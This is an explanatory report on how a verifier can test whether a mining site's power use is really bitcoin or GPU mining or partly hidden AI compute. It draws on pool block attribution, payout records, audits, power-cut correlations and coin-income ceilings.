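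Neither finding proves common ownership, as 0xB10C says. F2Pool builds its own templates, even though its coins moved together with those of several other pools. It is hard for a verifier to know which pool to ask about a block, because the details of the mine that found it may be held only by a smaller pool between the mine and the pool named on the block.

### A company with its own pool

The mining company MARA runs a pool for its own machines, so a block from MARA Pool can be attributed to the company. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (0xB10C, 2025) put the pool's share of the network at 5% and found that it was the only private pool among the five largest. In its *Shareholder Letter Q3 2025* (2025), MARA announced that it would stop publishing monthly production reports and told investors that they could watch its blocks arrive on the website mempool.space.

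The table compares MARA's reported production with the new coins in its pool's blocks, counting 3.125 bitcoins per block. The figures come from the shareholder letter, TheEnergyMag's *MARA Pool Mines Record Bitcoin Since January* (2024), TipRanks' *MARA Holdings produces 950 bitcoin in May* and TheEnergyMag's *MARA Holdings Reports $611 Million Net Loss for Q2 2026* (2026).

| Period | Blocks | New bitcoins in those blocks | Bitcoins MARA reported mining |
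|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 254 | 794 | 907 |
| May 2025 | 282 | 881 | 950 |
| July to September 2025 | 633 | 1,978 | 2,144 |
| April to June 2026 | 700 | 2,188 | 2,422 |

MARA's reported total is always higher than the pool's figure. In November 2024, the difference was 113 bitcoins. Transaction fees accounted for 27 of them, and the other 86 or so came from joint ventures, whose output the pool's figures leave out. An outsider can therefore check most of MARA's production on the blockchain, but has to rely on the company for nearly a tenth of it.

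Hashrate is harder to reconcile. In the second quarter of 2026, MARA reported 70.3 EH/s of energised hashrate, which is what its powered machines could compute. At the difficulties of that period, finding 700 blocks in 91 days would take an average of 48 to 60 EH/s, and chance adds an error of only about 4%. Making up the difference from the reported figure would take S21s drawing 190 to 390 MW, enough power for several runs like Parshall's.

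There are ordinary explanations. Machines stop for repairs or when power is expensive, the company may have added some machines late in the quarter, and joint ventures may mine elsewhere. TheEnergyMag's *MARA Sells Half of Mined Bitcoin for First Time* (2025) reports that MARA's machines achieved 88% of their installed hashrate in September 2025, an improvement on August. But a verifier who accepted the company's total without these details would leave hundreds of megawatts unchecked.

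A company may also attribute a discrepancy to luck. MARA said in 2025 that its pool's luck since launch had beaten the network average by more than 10%. The pool had found well over 1,000 blocks by then, and the standard error at 1,000 blocks is about 3%. An underestimate of the pool's hashrate seems a more likely explanation than luck, unless MARA calculates luck in an unusual way.

### From a company to a building

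Even a company's own pool combines the work of several sites. In early 2024 MARA, then called Marathon, was renting space for some of its machines at Applied Digital's 180 MW mine in Ellendale, North Dakota. TheEnergyMag's *MARA Pool Mines 11% More Bitcoin Blocks in Hashrate Recovery* (2024) reports that the company had 6.5 EH/s installed there in March but averaged only 0.9 EH/s, while the site was having long power outages.

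The missing 5.6 EH/s was a fifth of Marathon's total capacity, and the effect was visible on the blockchain. According to TheEnergyMag's *MARA Pool Ramps up Bitcoin Production as Uptime Improves* (2024), the pool's share of all mining rewards fell to 2.56% in February and recovered to 4.89% by the first half of July. An outsider could not have told from the blocks that the trouble was in Ellendale, because a second site, in Garden City, was also having outages. Only the companies' reports distinguished between the two.

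A change like this also takes a long time to show up. A verifier needs roughly 100 blocks to distinguish a 20% fall from bad luck, which would take nearly three weeks at the 5.2 blocks a day that MARA Pool was finding in June 2024.

A mine that is one customer among many at a large pool is practically invisible. If Foundry has 30% of the network, as it did in April 2025, a 100 MW mine full of S21s with an account there supplies less than 2% of the pool's hashrate. If the mine shut down for good, the pool would have to find about 12,000 more blocks before the loss stood out from chance, which would take around nine months, and other customers would have come and gone in that time.

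*Hashpower allocation in Pay-per-Share blockchain mining pools* (2025) describes how some pools offer solo mining, in which a customer keeps the whole reward for any block it finds. A solo miner's block can be traced to one customer, but in an ordinary pool the manager receives the reward, and the customer whose machine found the block isn't identified.

Block counts can't reveal small AI clusters. MARA installed its first ten racks of AI inference servers in late 2025 at its 300 MW mine in Granbury, Texas. Even if each rack drew 130 kW, the ten together would use less than half a percent of the site's capacity. MARA announced the racks, but nobody could have found them by counting its blocks.

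### The Cambridge mining map

Mining pools have more information about location than the blockchain contains, because they can see the internet address each customer's machines connect from. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance used this information to estimate each country's share of the world's mining from September 2019 to January 2022.

According to the map's methodology, each participating pool sorted its customers' internet addresses by country and sent Cambridge only the totals. Some pools also provided figures for Chinese provinces or American states. The researchers then scaled up the results to the whole network, assuming that an internet address shows where the machines are, that the participating pools are typical of all pools, and that the regional figures are typical of each country. The sample never covered more than 38% of the network's hashrate.

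The first assumption failed in several places. One pool's data showed so much mining in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that the researchers treated the figure as an error and divided it among other provinces. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) also gives Germany 3.06% of the world's mining and Ireland 1.97%, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country.

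China banned mining in June 2021. The map showed no mining there in July and August, then 22% of the world total in September. Nobody could have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. The researchers think many Chinese miners never stopped, and hid behind foreign relay services until they felt safer using local ones.

Cambridge believes that such errors are moderate in normal times, because a distant connection costs a miner some revenue. That is plausible, but a miner with something to hide may accept the loss. The map was least accurate just after the ban, when it would have been most useful to the authorities.

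Ordinary mining businesses also use relays. *CryptoCatch* (2026), a study of how to detect mining pools on the internet, examined several proxy programs, all of which could encrypt and forward miners' traffic. Work sent through a proxy reaches the pool from the proxy's address, which may be in a different city or country from the mining site.

An error that is small on a world map can be very large for a single site. On today's network, Ireland's 1.97% would be about 20 EH/s, the output of a 360 MW mine full of S21s. The map was designed to compare countries and is unsuitable for confirming that a particular mine exists. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) relies instead on a survey of mining firms, so its accuracy depends on which firms answer and how truthfully.

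### Hashrate that changes hands

A more basic limitation of pool accounts is that owners can sell their machines' hashrate. The buyer pays for a certain amount of hashing, and the seller's machines send their shares to the buyer's account. The work and the pool's records are genuine, but the machines may be in a building the buyer has never seen.

Lenders and business partners can also acquire a claim on hashrate. In December 2023, TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2023) reported that several pools were combining their rewards with AntPool's. It raised the possibility, without proof, that some had diverted hashrate to AntPool under financing agreements. It also noted that Binance Pool had started in 2020 partly as a proxy for BTC.com.

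Sales of hashrate can mislead a verifier. A buyer's account may show far more work than the buyer's own site could do, while a mine that has sold all its hashrate may have an empty account even though every machine is running. *Diversification Across Mining Pools* (2019) studies another legitimate practice, in which miners divide their hashrate among pools to reduce risk. A verifier who sees only one of these accounts will underestimate the mining and overestimate the unexplained power.

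The best way around these problems is to measure inside the building. An inspector can count the shares as they leave the machines, before they reach any pool, and compare them with the site's power draw over the same minutes. This works no matter who has bought the hashrate. The inspector can also ask the operator to switch off a hall and check that the share rate falls by the expected amount.

### Matching power cuts with falls in hashrate

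A verifier who can't enter a site may be able to use a power cut to link hashrate to it. If the site's electricity use and an account's hashrate suddenly drop at the same moment, the account's machines are probably at that site.

The best-documented attempt to locate miners in this way used a blackout in Xinjiang, China. In April 2021 a coal mine there flooded, and the safety inspections that followed shut down several power plants. Makarov and Schoar (2021), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, had already traced payments from the large pools to individual miners. Of 5,012 miners who had been earning rewards every day, 804 lost more than half their income during the blackout, including 460 who lost all of it. By 23 April, 608 of the 804 were back.

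The quick recovery makes it unlikely that most of these miners had changed pools. However, the blackout hit a whole region at once, so the method can place a miner in a province but can't identify the building. Many miners who lost only part of their income probably also had machines elsewhere.

Makarov and Schoar estimate that the blackout cut the whole network's hashrate by over 35%, while Scharnowski and Shi (2026), in *Bitcoin blackout*, found a fall of about 24%. The lower figure agrees with the Cambridge map, which placed about a quarter of the world's mining in Xinjiang. This suggests that the map was roughly right about at least one large region.

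A newer example came in January 2026, when many miners curtailed during a winter storm in the United States, cutting their electricity use because the grid was short of power or prices were high. BeInCrypto (2026) reports that hashrate fell from nearly 340 EH/s to about 242 at Foundry, and from 45 to 26 at Luxor, another pool serving North America. Foundry's loss later reached nearly 200 EH/s. AntPool and Binance Pool had smaller declines.

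CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin miners are making millions by shutting down* (2026) argues that curtailment caused the drop in hashrate, since the pool with the most American customers lost the most. This pattern is good evidence that the missing machines were in the storm's path, but it does not show whether their owners chose to stop or lost power, or identify any particular mine.

The article's figure for the whole network should also be treated with caution. It reports a 40% fall in hashrate, but also that the time between blocks rose to about 12 minutes. If blocks had been arriving at the usual ten-minute interval, a 40% fall would have raised it to nearly 17 minutes. A rise to 12 minutes implies a fall of about 17%. The two figures may cover different hours, and estimates based on a day or two of blocks are always rough.

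For a single site, the verifier needs the account's hashrate and the site's meter readings, both at short intervals. The half-converted mine from earlier shows how much these data can add. Half of its 80 MW went to AI servers, but from outside it looked like a genuine mine with old machines. Suppose that during a storm, the half-converted site and a genuine mine like that each cut their load by 40 MW, and the half-converted site does this by stopping its miners while keeping its AI customers online.

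| | Before the storm | After a 40 MW cut | After a total blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine mine with old machines | 80 MW, 2.3 EH/s | 40 MW, about 1.1 EH/s or more | 0 MW, 0 EH/s |
| Half-converted site | 80 MW, 2.3 EH/s | 40 MW, 0 EH/s | 0 MW, 0 EH/s |

The partial power cut distinguishes the two sites because the half-converted one still draws forty megawatts while producing no hashes. The claim that all its power goes to mining is therefore false. A total blackout lets the verifier locate the machines but does not distinguish the two sites.

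With several partial cuts, the verifier can plot power against hashrate and fit a line:

site power = power used at zero hashrate + (J/TH × hashrate).

The slope is the efficiency of the machines that stopped, and the verifier can compare it with the efficiency of the models the operator says it owns. The first term is power that does not vary with mining. It includes lighting and some of the cooling, but a value of tens of megawatts would need an explanation.

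Operators usually stop their least efficient machines first, so the points may not lie on one line. The result depends on which machines stop, which the operator normally decides, so the test is stronger if the verifier chooses which hall to shut down. A storm affects many mines at once, so a local fault, such as a failed transformer, is better evidence that an account belongs to a particular building.

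### What missing blocks do not show

A verifier can use blocks to confirm that a company with its own pool is mining on roughly the scale it claims. This works for a single site only if the operator has just one site and sends all its rewards to an address the verifier knows. In that case, a month without a block would be strong evidence against a claim to run a 100 MW mine.

A block's absence from Bitcoin's chain would still not prove that a site never mined it, because valid blocks sometimes fail to become part of the chain. *Introducing the Merge Mining Monitor* (2026) reports 20 such blocks, which Foundry produced over about 20 hours in September 2025. Their loss apparently went unnoticed for months. The evidence came from copies of Bitcoin headers kept by some smaller block chains, which accept those headers as proof of work for their own blocks, a practice called merged mining.

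All 20 headers met Bitcoin's target, so the machines had done the work. Thirteen carried Foundry's tag, and the other seven paid its known address on one of the smaller chains. None of the services that monitor the Bitcoin network had recorded them. The developer has tentatively concluded that something failed when the pool tried to submit its blocks, although a commenter suggested that the blocks may have broken another Bitcoin rule.

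On the public chain, Foundry found 20 of that period's 113 blocks, or 18%, compared with its usual 29%. With the lost blocks included, it found 40 of 133, or 30%. The public count alone would have suggested that about two-fifths of the pool's machines had stopped, but all of them were apparently running as usual. The pool lost about 47 bitcoins in new coins, plus fees. Its customers probably noticed nothing, because Foundry pays them for their shares whether or not its blocks succeed.

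A verifier who finds fewer blocks than expected should ask for the shares before concluding that the machines were off. The blocks may have been lost, or the site may have changed pools, sold its hashrate or mined Bitcoin Cash with the same machines.

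## Pool payouts and the accounts of a mine

Pools keep their customers' shares private, but they pay for those shares, and the payments leave records. A verifier who knows how a pool calculates its payments can estimate how much hashing a mine did from the bitcoins it received alone.

### How pools pay for hashing

Under pay-per-share (PPS), the pool pays a fixed amount for every share, whether or not it finds any blocks. Rosenfeld gives the amount as

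payment per share = (1 − *f*) × *p* × *B*,

where *f* is the pool's fee, *p* is the chance that a share also makes a valid block, and *B* is the reward for a block. At the difficulty in force from 27 November 2026, a share of difficulty one million has about one chance in 145 million of making a block. The block subsidy, meaning the new coins in each block, is 3.125 bitcoins, so the share is worth about two hundred-millionths of a bitcoin before the pool's fee. A 100 MW mine full of S21s submits some 115 million of these shares a day.

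Plain PPS leaves out transaction fees, because the pool doesn't yet know them when it pays. Full pay-per-share (FPPS) adds an estimate based on the average fees in recent blocks.

Under pay-per-last-N-shares (PPLNS), a pool pays only when it finds a block, and it divides the reward among the last *N* shares. According to *RPPLNS* (2021), which proposes a randomised version of the scheme, pools typically set *N* to twice the average number of shares needed to find a block. A pool with 1% of the network finds a block about every 17 hours, so each payment covers roughly the previous 33 hours of work. A miner can therefore receive payment a day or more after using the electricity.

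| Scheme | When the pool pays | Who bears the pool's bad luck | Error from the pool's luck in a month's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPS or FPPS | For every share | The pool | None |
| PPLNS, pool with 30% of the network | When it finds a block | The miners | About 3% |
| PPLNS, pool with 1% of the network | When it finds a block | The miners | About 15% |

Income tracks hashrate most closely under plain PPS. According to BTC Mining Markets, until the next halving, the cut in the subsidy that comes about every four years, PPS income per unit of hashrate depends only on difficulty. FPPS income currently tracks hashrate almost as closely because fees are small. They averaged 0.61% of the subsidy between 14 and 27 November, ranging from 0.40% to 0.93% a day. A verifier who used the average for every day would misjudge the hashrate by less than half a percent.

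A pool that pays its customers in full even when it finds fewer blocks than expected charges higher fees and needs large reserves. By Rosenfeld's formula, a pay-per-share (PPS) pool with a 2% fee needs about 360 bitcoins in reserve to keep its chance of eventually going bankrupt below 1%. If a pool fails, a verifier may lose the best independent record of its customers' work.

### What a mine should earn

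A simple formula gives the income to expect:

expected daily income = site hashrate ÷ network hashrate × 144 × (block subsidy + average fees) × (1 − pool fee).

A 100 MW mine full of S21s computes about 5.7 EH/s. On a network of 1,000 EH/s, it should earn about 2.6 bitcoins a day, not counting transaction fees or the pool's fee. It uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a day.

The 144 in the formula can cause errors here, as it can when predicting blocks. Between 14 and 27 November, the network averaged 1,038 EH/s, from which the formula predicts 2.47 bitcoins a day, but the mine would have earned 2.66 at the PPS rate for those two weeks. A verifier relying on the formula would have overestimated the site's mining by nearly 8%, enough to hide almost 8 MW of other use. Using the network hashrate implied by the difficulty, 965 EH/s for that period, removes the error.

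Difficulty rose on 27 November. At the new FPPS rate, the mine earns about 2.48 bitcoins a day before the pool's fee.

Miners convert this into money using the hashprice, the daily income from one petahash per second (PH/s), or 1,000 TH/s. *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) reports a hashprice of $19.04 on 6 December 2026. A week earlier it had been $25.93, which was itself a record low. At $19.04, the 100 MW mine takes in about $108,500 a day, or 4.5 cents per kWh. This hashprice implies a bitcoin price of roughly $43,700, compared with $59,864 on 27 November.

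Payouts measured in bitcoins are more useful for checking a mining claim than payouts measured in dollars. In the earlier example, a 100 MW site mines with 68 MW and uses the other 32 MW for a training run. It would earn 1.69 bitcoins a day instead of 2.48. A month of block counts would be weak evidence of the difference, but FPPS payouts would make the shortfall obvious after one day, provided the verifier knew that the machines were S21s and that the site had only one pool account.

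### Which records to compare

The verifier divides the day's pool payment by the pool's rate per PH/s, after its fee, to get the average hashrate. Multiplying that hashrate by the machines' measured J/TH gives the power used for mining, and subtracting this from the day's average metered power gives the unexplained power. The calculation is the same when the hashrate comes from shares.

Some pool contracts suit this comparison well. In its accounts for 2025, the mining company Cipher Digital (2026) describes contracts that run for 24 hours from midnight UTC. The pool pays once for each period, even if it has found no blocks. A verifier could compare each payment with the meter readings for the same 24 hours.

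Other records can support or contradict the result.

| Record | Who holds it | How independent it is of the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pool statements | The pool | High if the pool sends them directly, unless the operator owns the pool |
| Read-only access to the pool account | The pool, with the operator's permission | The data come from the pool, but the operator chooses which accounts to show |
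| Wallet receipts | The public block chain | Nobody can easily alter them, but the operator has to say which wallets it owns |
| Coin sales | An exchange or broker | Fairly high |
| Electricity bills | The utility | High, unless the site generates its own power or a landlord supplies it |
| Machine purchases | The manufacturer or dealer, and customs | High for the sale, but they don't show where the machines went |
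| Tax returns | The operator and the tax authority | Low, because the operator supplies the figures, though it risks a penalty for lying |

Several of these records may repeat the same number, because an operator usually prepares its tax return from its own books and its books from the pool's statements. If all three agree, the bookkeeping is consistent, but the verifier still has only one piece of evidence about the hashing. Pool statements and electricity bills make the best pair because they come from two companies that are normally independent of each other.

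Wallet receipts need to be sorted by source before they can be used to measure mining. In 2025 Cipher received bitcoins worth $199.6 million from mining, $25.8 million from companies it partly owned and $16.6 million from a loan, and it bought another $2.4 million worth. Anyone who added these up would have overestimated the company's own mining by 22%. Anyone who relied on a statement from one pool could have underestimated it, since Foundry paid Cipher $157.0 million that year, only about four-fifths of its mining receipts.

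Coin sales are the weakest evidence in the table because they depend on when a company needs cash. Daodu reports that MARA sold 13,597 bitcoins in the weeks after 30 September 2026, about as many as it would mine in a year and a half at its third-quarter rate. Bitdeer mined nearly 4,000 bitcoins in the third quarter and had 47 left when the quarter ended.

The figures that companies publish for investors may also be peaks rather than measures of the month's mining. CleanSpark's *Increases bitcoin holdings to 13,924*, an update for June 2026, defines operational hashrate as the highest hashrate the company's machines have ever reached together, and its figure for megawatts used is also a maximum. A verifier could divide one by the other to get a rough efficiency for the machines at their peak, but could not use either figure to work out how much mining the company did in June.

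### How auditors check mining revenue

Auditors of listed miners already make many of these comparisons, though they do so to check whether the company has reported its revenue correctly. CPA Canada's *Auditing Mining Revenue of Entities Engaged in Crypto-Asset Mining* (2022), a guide from the Canadian accountants' body, recommends calculating the expected income and investigating any difference from the actual payouts. Its formula is essentially the one above, without transaction fees.

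The guide gives the example of one 110 TH/s machine running throughout 2021. The machine uses the same electricity in May and July, but its expected income in bitcoins is 61% higher in July because the network's hashrate had fallen by 38%. An auditor who applied the year's average to every month would have found a large discrepancy in July at an honest mine.

CPA Canada also advises auditors to compare the machines' electricity use with the utility bill, and to use the comparison to test managers' claims about how long the machines ran. This is the closest an ordinary audit comes to looking for unexplained power use.

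Coins in a wallet don't prove to an auditor that the company mined them, because it might have borrowed them or received them from a related business. The blockchain records the transfer but not the reason for it. Confirmation from the pool helps, but CPA Canada found that most pools in Canada had no independent report on their internal controls at the time. Without such a report, the auditor often has to rely on the miner's own hashrate records, which are less independent than the pool's.

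The audit of Cipher's 2024 accounts, when the company was still called Cipher Mining, shows how this works in practice. The audit firm Marcum treated mining revenue as one of the two most difficult matters in the audit. Its staff:

- visited the company's mine in Odessa, Texas, and its joint-venture sites, where they observed the security controls and the stock of machines
- traced some of the financial and performance data to the block chain
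- asked the pool to confirm the main contract terms, the total rewards and the wallet addresses it had paid
- compared the reported revenue with their own expectations
- asked the custodians of the company's wallets to confirm the balances at the end of the year.

Marcum concluded that the accounts were fair but gave an adverse opinion on the company's internal controls because of a material weakness, a flaw serious enough that a large error could go unnoticed. Its opinion on the accounts is good evidence that the company earned roughly the mining revenue it reported, but the weakness in the controls is a reason for a verifier to prefer the pool's records to the company's own.

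*Inspection Observations Related to Public Company Audits Involving Crypto Assets* (2023), by the staff of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, describes audits that did not properly test whether mining revenue was real. In others, the auditors had not understood the company's terms with its pool, even though the revenue was large enough to matter. The staff want auditors to test the pool's data before relying on it.

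Even a thorough audit could miss a small AI cluster at one of a company's mining sites. Auditors look for errors large enough to affect investors across the company as a whole, and the cluster might not noticeably change total mining revenue or the total power bill. Accounting categories are also too broad to show what each site does. Cipher reported its entire business as a single segment, Bitcoin mining, in its 2025 accounts, although it had already agreed a lease with Fluidstack, an AI cloud provider, for its Barber Lake site.

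### Does a loss mean that a mine is hiding something?

A mine can spend more on electricity than it earns in bitcoins without being a cover for another business. Such a mine seems to need some other income, but many honest mines lose money, and a mine can start losing money without changing anything it does.

The table shows the highest electricity price at which each machine covers its own power bill. It leaves out cooling, pool fees, wages and repairs.

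| Machine | J/TH | Break-even on 29 November 2026 | Break-even on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S23 Hyd | 9.5 | 11.4 cents per kWh | 8.4 cents per kWh |
| S21 XP | 13.5 | 8.0 cents | 5.9 cents |
| S21 | 17.5 | 6.2 cents | 4.5 cents |
| S19 | 29.5 | 3.7 cents | 2.7 cents |

At 5 cents per kWh, the 100 MW mine full of S21s made about $28,000 a day after paying for electricity on 29 November. A week later, with the same machines doing the same work, it was losing $11,500 a day.

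A company's reported loss is an even poorer guide. CleanSpark lost $378.3 million in the first three months of 2026 on revenue of $136.4 million. It held $925.2 million in bitcoin at the end of March, and a 15% fall in the price would reduce the value of that holding by more than the quarter's revenue. Cipher lost $822.2 million in 2025. Its accounts include changes in the value of its bitcoin and of warrants it had given to Google, neither of which is related to how its sites use electricity.

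If a mine is losing money on electricity, the first thing to check is its power contract. A miner who fixed a price of 3 cents per kWh years ago can still make a profit when the market price is 5 cents. Some contracts also require the miner to pay for power even if it goes unused. Stopping the machines would then save nothing, so earning even 1 cent of bitcoin per kWh is better than earning none. But if the miner can resell the power, continuing to mine at a loss is harder to explain.

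Grid operators sometimes pay large customers to be ready to cut their demand when power is short. A mine may need to be running to have any demand to cut, so the payments can make it worth mining at a small loss. A payment of half a cent per kWh would be enough for the S21 mine in the example.

A mine can also report a loss because of machines it has already paid for. Once a miner has bought machines, it makes sense to run them as long as they earn more than their running costs, even if they never earn back their price. Cipher spreads the cost of its machines over three years, so it could report a loss in a year when mining brought in more cash than it used.

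Miners may also say that they expect the price of bitcoin to rise. This is the least convincing explanation, because the owner of the S21 mine spends $120,000 on electricity to produce $108,500 worth of bitcoin, and could buy more bitcoin with the same money. Waiting for difficulty to fall is more reasonable, but may not be enough. Belov reports an estimated cut of 6.59% at the next adjustment, which would raise the S21's break-even electricity price only to about 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

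The economic argument is most useful when an operator blames a low hashrate on old machines. The half-converted site described earlier draws 80 MW and produces 2.3 EH/s, the same as a genuine mine whose machines average 35 J/TH. At the December hashprice, such a mine breaks even at 2.3 cents per kWh. If it pays 5 cents, it loses about $52,000 a day. The operator may have a good reason to keep it running, but the verifier should ask to see the power contract as well as the machines.

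A very large loss that goes on for years is harder to excuse. *Hashpower allocation in Pay-per-Share blockchain mining pools* estimates that a hypothetical French mine with 800 machines would spend €276,480 a month on electricity and earn €54,014. Those machines are inefficient by current standards, but even S21s doing the same amount of hashing would use about €85,000 of electricity a month. A verifier who found a mine like this still running after several years would have good reason to ask who was paying for it.

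A profitable mine could still contain a small AI cluster, so profit does not clear an operator either. Unusually high income does not point to AI, because mining can also produce it. TheEnergyMag estimated in September 2026 that an ASIC mining the cryptocurrency Zcash earned $586 per megawatt-hour, more than three times what the median AI landlord earned.

### When payouts match, and when they are missing

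If a pool confirms a year of payments for 5.7 EH/s, and a 100 MW site has enough working S21s to produce that hashrate, the payments strongly support the mining claim. The pool would be unlikely to spend its own money on work that nobody had done. The main remaining doubt is whether the machines at that site did the work, since one account can cover several sites and owners can sell their hashrate.

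Missing payouts are weaker evidence against the claim because, like missing blocks, they can have innocent explanations, such as a second pool or a sale of hashrate. With PPLNS, the pool may also have found few blocks that month.

Most of these explanations are easy to check. If the operator of the site that earns 1.69 bitcoins a day says the other 0.79 went to an account at a second pool, that pool will have a record of it. If the operator sold the hashrate, there will be a contract and a payment from the buyer. A verifier should therefore ask about a shortfall before treating it as a sign of deception. If the operator can't produce any such record, the verifier has good reason to inspect the site.

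These checks expose many details of an honest miner's business. A pool account can show when individual machines were running, and combined with the electricity bills it shows what each bitcoin costs to produce. A competitor, or a power supplier negotiating a new contract, would find that very useful. Cipher left parts of a 2023 purchase contract with Bitmain out of its public filings, saying that publishing them would harm its competitive position.

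Wallet addresses are even more sensitive. The blockchain is public and permanent, so anyone who learns an address can see every payment into and out of it, including future ones. A leak could show thieves how much the miner holds. If the site hosts machines for other miners, the records would also expose those customers.

To compare payouts with electricity use, the verifier needs only daily totals from the pool, without records for each machine, and the operator can use a separate address for that site's payments. An independent auditor could also examine the full records in confidence and tell the verifier only how many megawatts the payouts account for, with a margin of error. The verifier would then have to trust that the auditor had found all the accounts and used the right efficiency for the machines.

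## Claims to mine with GPUs

A claim to mine with GPUs is harder to check than a claim to mine with ASICs, because the owner of a GPU can switch it between mining and AI by changing the software. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) describes a video in which a miner moves five GPUs from an AI rental service to mining a new coin called Pearl. A large site could make the same switch without changing its chips, cooling or grid connection.

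An inspector who finds mining software running on the GPUs has confirmed the mining claim only for that moment. The verifier also needs to know which coin the site mines, and whether mining that coin could plausibly use as much power as the site draws.

### What GPUs could mine after Ethereum

When Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, GPU owners could move to several smaller coins. The largest was Ethereum Classic, which had split from Ethereum in 2016 and used almost the same hash function. Others included Ravencoin, Ergo, Flux, Conflux and Kaspa. Some miners also launched EthereumPoW, a copy of Ethereum that kept mining.

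None of these coins could replace the lost income. Ethereum had been paying its miners about 13,000 coins a day, worth roughly $20 million. Ethereum Classic paid about 17,000 of its own coins, worth around $600,000. If all of Ethereum's miners had moved there, each would have earned about 3% of their previous income while using the same electricity.

Many GPU miners moved to other coins anyway. Ethereum Classic's hashrate more than tripled within about a day, and Ravencoin's and Ergo's also jumped. A coin's daily payout does not grow when more miners arrive, so tripling the hashrate cuts each machine's income to a third. Most GPUs were soon losing money at ordinary electricity prices, and many owners switched them off over the following weeks. Ethereum Classic's hashrate fell well below its peak but stayed higher than before the Merge.

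ASIC manufacturers have since taken over some of the coins that GPUs used to mine.

| Coin | Main hardware in September 2022 | Main hardware since |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum Classic | GPUs and some ASICs | Mostly ASICs |
| Kaspa | GPUs | ASICs, from 2023 |
| Alephium | GPUs | ASICs, from 2024 |
| Ravencoin, Ergo | GPUs | GPUs |
| Zcash | ASICs | ASICs |
| Monero | CPUs (ordinary computer processors) | CPUs |
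| Pearl | Not yet launched | GPUs |

A claim to mine Kaspa with GPUs now has much the same problem as a claim to mine Bitcoin with them. Most coins still open to GPUs pay very little. MiningBoard's *Pearl Mining Hardware*, a page on a site that tracks mining income, lists an income of 0.21 cents a day for each million hashes per second of Ethash, Ethereum's old hash function. Each Ethash hash reads about 8 kilobytes of memory, so memory speed limits a GPU's hashrate. An RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, can compute about 114 million hashes per second and would earn 24 cents a day. If the card draws 300 watts, that income covers its power bill only where electricity costs less than 3.3 cents per kWh.

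### How much power a coin can pay for

A coin's total payout limits how much electricity its miners can buy without losing money:

maximum power in MW = daily income of all miners ÷ (24,000 × electricity price per kWh).

If a coin pays its miners a total of $300,000 a day and electricity costs 5 cents per kWh, they can afford 6 million kWh a day, or an average of 250 MW across the whole network. A site that claims to use 100 MW to mine this coin is claiming about 40% of the network's electricity. If its machines are as efficient as everyone else's, it should also receive about 40% of the coins.

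At the same price, a 100 MW site spends $120,000 a day on power. It cannot break even on a coin whose total daily payout is less than that, even if it is the only miner. Ravencoin, for example, issues 1,250 coins a minute, or 1.8 million a day. Each coin would have to be worth at least 6.7 cents for the entire output to cover the site's power bill. At one cent per coin, the output would cover the power for only 15 MW of mining worldwide.

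An operator can choose to lose money, so a claim above the ceiling is implausible rather than impossible. Several other things weaken the bound:

- **Cheap power** raises it. At 2.5 cents per kWh, the $300,000 coin can sustain 500 MW.
- **Several coins** can share a site's GPUs, so the verifier has to add up the income from every coin the operator claims to mine.
- **Price swings** move the ceiling. Basu reports that Pearl's price went from $0.30 to $1.70 and back to $0.61 between 22 and 31 May 2026. A verifier should use the average income over the period of the claim.
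- **Speculation** keeps some miners going at a loss. Basu compares their spending to buying an option on a coin whose price might soar.
- **Other income** may pay for the electricity, including payments from AI customers if the mining is a by-product of their work.

Hardware costs, by contrast, reduce the amount of power a coin can support over several years below the formula's estimate, because a miner has to pay for GPUs as well as electricity. A quoted price can also overstate what miners earn if few people trade the coin, because a site that received 40% of the supply might not find buyers at that price.

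### Would a 100 MW site show up on Pearl?

Pearl is a good test because it pays far more than older GPU coins and the size of its network is public. On 3 June 2026, the mining pool Kryptex listed Pearl's price as $0.759 and its issuance as about 1.69 million coins a day. Miners were earning about $1.28 million a day, which could buy at most 1,070 MW of continuous power at 5 cents per kWh. Blocks were arriving every 136 seconds, faster than the 194-second target given by another pool, Suprnova. At the target rate, miners could have bought at most about 750 MW.

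Either ceiling would allow a 100 MW claim, but Pearl was using far less power than either ceiling. Basu estimated a few days earlier that the network's hashrate equalled that of 320,000 RTX 3090s, which would draw 112 MW. The actual draw may have been lower, since newer cards do more of Pearl's work per watt.

Hardware costs explain most of the gap between the ceiling and Basu's estimate of actual use. Basu assumes that miners could rent a 350-watt RTX 3090 for 20 cents an hour, or about 57 cents for each kWh it used. Using 57 cents in the formula instead of 5 cents lowers the 3 June ceiling to 93 MW, close to Basu's estimate. Owners who bought their cards years ago have lower costs, so 93 MW is a rough guide to the network's likely size rather than a firm limit.

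The network's hashrate is a much better test of the claim. Pearl's figures are in hashes per second, but they count pieces of matrix arithmetic, so they are not comparable with Bitcoin's. Basu gives about 75 TH/s for an RTX 3090 and 500 to 700 TH/s for an H100. The table uses 600 TH/s for the H100 and the earlier estimate that a 100 MW hall can run about 73,000 H100s after allowing for cooling. The RTX 3090 row does not allow for cooling.

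| Hardware in the 100 MW site | Expected hashrate | Compared with the network on 3 June (26.7 EH/s) | Compared with the network on 19 July (45.5 EH/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090s | 21 EH/s | 80% | 47% |
| H100s | 44 EH/s | 164% | 96% |

No site could have been mining Pearl at full speed with 100 MW of H100s on 3 June, because it would have produced more hashrate than the entire network. In July, when Kryptex's *PRL mining pool* recorded a larger network total, a site making this claim would have had to produce almost all of it. The verifier could have refuted the claim without visiting the site.

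A smaller claim is harder to test this way. A 10 MW hall of H100s would have supplied about a tenth of the July network, but the network had grown by 70% in the previous six weeks, so nobody could have picked out one new site from that growth. The verifier would need the site's own shares or payouts. Payouts should be plentiful, because Pearl's target is about 445 blocks a day, compared with Bitcoin's 144. A miner with a tenth of the network would find about 1,300 blocks a month, so luck would add an error of less than 3%.

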